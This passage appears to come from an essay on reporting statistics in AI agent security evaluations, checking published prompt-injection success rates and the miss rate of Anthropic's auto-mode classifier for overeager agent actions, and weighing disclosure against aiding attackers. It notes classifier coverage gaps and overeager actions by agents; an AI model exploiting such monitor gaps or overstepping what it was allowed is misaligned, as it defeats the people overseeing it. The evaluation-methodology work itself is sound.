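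| Published rate | Stated base | Range for the count | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.83% (attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex) | 720 | 41.94 to 42.01 | 42 |
| 17% (overeager actions missed, both stages) | 52 | 8.58 to 9.10 | 9 |
| 6.6% (overeager actions missed, first stage) | 52 | 3.41 to 3.46 | None |
| 38.63% (attacks that succeeded against DataSentinel) | 629 | 242.95 to 243.01 | 243 |
| 46.38% (tasks completed under attack with DataSentinel) | 629 | 291.70 to 291.76 | None |

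The 6.6% is from Anthropic's first post on auto mode. Leaving out some of the 52 actions couldn't produce it, because the smallest base that gives 6.6% is 61 (4 / 61). Repeated passes over the 52 actions could produce it. For example, seven passes would give 364 verdicts, and 24 misses out of 364 is 6.6%, though no number of misses gives 6.6% with five or ten passes. The post doesn't mention repeated passes or another base.

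The last two rows describe DataSentinel, a rival defence in *PromptArmor*'s table. One of its rates matches a whole number of cases out of 629 scenarios, but the other, 46.38%, doesn't. The largest denominator below 629 that gives 46.38% is 621 (288 / 621), which would mean that eight scenarios were missing from one column. An average of several rates or a misprint would explain the mismatch equally well. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask the researchers, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

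Passing the check can be weak evidence, because a wrong base can also pass. The chance of that is roughly the width of the range, n × 2h, which is 7% for the 5.83% but 52% for the 17%. Once the width reaches 1, every rate passes, so the check can't test whole percentages on 100 or more items, or percentages with one decimal on 1,000 or more. Anthropic's 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic leaks, for example, would pass whether or not it was correct.

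Rates are easiest to check when the base is small. Nguyen and colleagues tested each attack on 50 requests per model, so each of those rates must be a multiple of 2%, and all of them are. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) uses 40 attacked runs for each combination of model and defence, so its rates must be multiples of 2.5%. For Llama, it reports attack success rates of 2.5% with the CaMeL defence and 5% with PromptArmor. These are one and two successes out of 40, too small a difference to rank the defences.

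### Rewriting a headline

Someone who read only the results table in Anthropic's post might write: "Auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions." The full version would be:

> With both stages on, auto mode's classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, allowed about 9 of 52 real overeager actions (17%, 95% Wilson interval 9.4% to 29.7% if the actions are independent). The set contains only actions that an Anthropic employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. Four figures are unknown: the exact number of misses, the number of passes over the 52 actions, the number of sessions the actions came from, and the share of dangerous actions that never reach the classifier.

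The count is only "about 9" because the 6.6% in the row above it is odd. If the classifier judged each action several times, 17% could correspond to many different counts. The number of sessions affects the interval because actions from the same session may be correlated.

The last unknown, the classifier's coverage, could change the meaning of the result most. Claude Code allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without running the classifier. Anthropic exempts project edits because users can review them through version control.

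An editor with no room for all this could still write, "Auto mode's classifier allowed about 9 of 52 known overeager actions." This version is four words longer than the original. It replaces "dangerous actions" with the kind that Anthropic tested, and it lets readers see that the base is too small to take the percentage too precisely.

### Length and disclosure

A report can give a full accounting and still be readable. Most readers need only the headline and don't have to work through something like the minimum record, with each prompt and response in order. System A's two tables fit in an appendix of less than a page. The numerator and denominator have to stay in the headline, because a journalist or a salesperson will often quote that sentence without the appendix.

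Reporting the counts also takes little extra work, since the evaluators need the same logs to calculate the rate. Repeating the runs does cost money. One run of the 400 cases in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* took between 0.5 and 2.4 hours of GPU time, and comparing a defended agent with an undefended one, with eight runs of each, took 8 to 38 hours. A small team that can't afford this can publish a single run and state that it ran the evaluation only once.

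A more serious objection is that full accounting reveals too much. A list of the scenarios a product fails would help attackers choose where to start. Publishing the test items can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason.

Readers can check a rate using a few numbers that don't identify any test items. For the 72 scenarios behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83%, eleven numbers would be enough: how many scenarios had no successful attacks, how many had one, and so on up to ten. From those, a reader could calculate the case rate, the clustered standard error and the expected case rate for fewer attempts. Comparing two systems takes only the four numbers in the paired table.

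A breakdown by type of attack is riskier, because it shows where a product is weakest. A developer who hasn't yet fixed a weakness can reasonably delay publishing it, as long as the total still includes the failures and the report says that the breakdown is missing. Counts from real use can also reveal how many customers a company has, so a rounded base such as "about 10,000 calls" is a reasonable compromise. If the developer withholds any details, an outside evaluator can check the published counts against the full logs under a confidentiality agreement.
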